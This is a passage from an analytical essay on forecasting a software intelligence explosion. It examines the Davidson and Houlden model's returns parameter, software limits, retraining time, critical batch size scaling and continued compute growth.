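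The last step allows for research getting harder before ASARA arrives. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 OOMs from its limits and that r falls steadily to zero over that distance, so each OOM lowers it by 0.17. They expect about 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, which gives

1.7 − 3 × 0.17 = 1.19,

or about 1.2. If the limits are only 7 OOMs away, each OOM lowers r by 0.243 and the result is 0.97. Progress would then slow down from the first doubling. Whether longer training counts as software can therefore decide whether the middle forecast includes any acceleration.

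The table applies both changes together, with 8 for the initial speed-up and 0.3 for p.

| OOMs removed | Distance used to estimate r (OOMs) | Starting r | Ceiling after ASARA (years of progress) | Progress before slowing (years) | Progress in the first year (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.19 | 11 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.13 | 10 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.06 | 9 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.97 | 8 | None | 2.7 |

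Removing 3 OOMs lowers the middle forecast from well above three years of progress to slightly below three. Most of that drop comes from the lower r. A forecaster who thinks longer training gives only about a tenfold gain, as the estimate from energy and fertility suggested, would remove 2 of the middle estimate's 3 OOMs and still get a little over three years.

However, Davidson and Houlden use their estimate of r to describe the decline before ASARA, but their figure of about 10 OOMs seems to be the distance that remains after ASARA. In a variant of the model that starts earlier, they put the limits 14 OOMs away, with 3 before ASARA and 11 after it. Using 14 in the calculation gives an r of 1.34 when ASARA arrives. Removing 3 OOMs for longer training lowers r to 1.24, which is still above 1. In this version, r would start below 1 only if the ceiling were less than about 4.3 OOMs beyond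 ASARA.

The fall to 0.97 is therefore less robust than it looks. Longer training still affects the starting value of r, but only about half as much when the distances are consistent. This effect is also small compared with the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Davidson and Houlden use for r.

It is also uncertain whether r declines in a straight line. Davidson has said that r could fall below 1 after a few OOMs of progress, even if it starts at 4 and the limits are 15 OOMs away. If so, the model's estimate of the chance of ten years of progress in one year is too high, and raising distant limits by a few OOMs would make little difference.

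### Training runs that have to get shorter

The standard simulation has no separate step for training a new model. In practice, many software improvements require training a new model from scratch, which takes about three months for a leading model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time.

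Davidson and Houlden include this in a variant of their model. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the length of a training run has to halve, which uses up one software doubling. If software would otherwise have to double five times for the pace to double, it now has to double six times. In the formula for the next doubling time, the exponent x = p(1/r − 1) becomes

x / (1 + |x|).

The change barely affects the forecasts. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one rises from 56% to 57%, and the chance of fitting ten years into one rises from 17% to 19%. The adjustment also makes progress slow down more gradually once r is below 1, when developers can use longer training runs again, and this keeps the chances from falling.

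With the middle inputs, the pace of progress peaks about a third above its starting level, so training runs need to shrink by only about a quarter. At the extreme, if r starts at 3.6 and the ceiling is 11 years away, the pace rises about 300-fold even in the retraining variant, and a three-month training run would have to shrink to about seven hours.

Forethought also tried a simpler model in which a training run still takes 100 days when AI automates research. The developer divides its compute equally between research and retraining. With one set of inputs, the explosion takes about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. Starting with 30-day runs instead reduces the 16 months to 10. The delays are larger than in the retraining variant because developers have not shortened their training runs before the explosion begins. Some improvements, such as better prompting and tools, need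 no retraining and could still speed up the explosion.

All of this assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips working in parallel. Forethought notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. The assumption is especially doubtful for the gain from longer training, because training on more data usually requires more sequential updates.

### How far parallel processing can help

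A developer can shorten a training run by using larger batches. Up to a point, doubling the batch halves the number of updates. Beyond that point, the developer needs extra data and compute to reach the same result. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical batch size as the one at which training takes 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict.

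They trained language models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters and measured how many updates each needed to reach a target loss. The critical batch size grew with the amount of data but hardly at all with the size of the network. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47,

where D is the number of training tokens and the batch size is also in tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) found a similar exponent with different networks, data and training settings. In a simplified mathematical problem, Zhang and colleagues also showed that the exponent should be less than a half. If this holds for large networks, a hundred times as much data always requires at least ten times as many updates.

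By the formula, training the same network on 1,000 times as much data raises the critical batch size 26-fold, so training takes 39 times as many updates. Even with 26 times as many chips to process the larger batches, a three-month run would last almost ten years. Adding still more chips could shorten the run only by making each update faster or by wasting compute on batches above the critical size.

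Moving the same compute to a smaller network is much easier. In the Chinchilla calculation, the best use of a lifetime's compute is a network about 3,000 times smaller than the brain, trained on 3,000 times as much data. Training it takes about 70 times as many updates, but each update takes a seventieth of the computation. The run lasts no longer if the chips can complete each update 70 times as fast.

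Adding chips can't speed up updates indefinitely, because signals take time to pass between chips and through the layers of the model. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that, with the hardware and methods of the time, these delays make chips less productive in runs above 1e28 FLOP and rule out runs above 1e31. Davidson and Houlden assume 1e28 FLOP for training ASARA, which is the lower of these limits. Much larger batches, or faster networks combined with a tenfold cut in delays, could raise the limits by at least a few orders of magnitude.

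A balanced run of 1e28 FLOP would use about 180 trillion tokens. The formula gives a critical batch of 115 million tokens, so the run would need about 1.6 million updates, or one every five seconds over three months. To finish in seven hours, it would need 60 updates a second. A 300-fold gain in efficiency would also reduce the data needed, but the run would still need about 13 updates a second. Using a network a tenth of the size with ten times as much data would raise that to about 45.

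These are extrapolations from small models, and real runs already depart from the formula. For DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 52 million tokens, but DeepSeek's batches grew to 94 million. Better training methods may also help. Li, Bu and Xu (2026) varied the batch size during training in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* and reduced the compute needed by 6–15%. Their schedules could also reach the same loss in significantly fewer updates. These savings are useful but small compared with a 70-fold increase in the number of updates.

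A slow explosion would leave time to balance network size and data, and so to train on far more data than a person gets. In the fastest scenarios, developers might have to give up part of the gain and train larger networks on less data, because those need fewer updates. Ten years of progress in a single year is also most likely in these scenarios, so the higher ceiling on software improvement may be hardest to reach when it matters most.

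### If compute keeps growing

Davidson and Houlden expect compute to keep growing in reality. In another variant of their model, compute grows 4,096-fold over five years and AI's contribution to research increases gradually from a small boost to full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, close to the standard result, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They think the increase probably comes from the higher inputs they chose for this variant, a middle value of 1.7 for r and 14 OOMs for the distance to the limits.

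With that much extra compute, a developer could train a brain-sized network for about 4,000 times as long without any new ideas. The longer training could improve AI even if it isn't a software gain. But if a forecast includes the direct benefit of the extra compute and also raises the software ceiling to account for the same longer training, it counts some of the progress twice.

Forethought suggests in its 2026 article on data bottlenecks that progress in algorithms might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some algorithms work better at larger scale. This would halve r and could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, a much larger change than any reasonable treatment of longer training would cause. But Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for fixed hardware, so halving it again would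 probably count part of that effect twice.

AI research would still speed up if r were below 1 and compute kept growing. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates that automation would then make software progress 3.3 times as fast and overall AI progress 2.1 times as fast. The contribution of the feedback loop is proportional to 1 / (1 − r), so it is very large when r is just below 1. Lowering an estimate of r from 1.03 to 0.97 therefore doesn't change the forecast from an explosion to business as usual.
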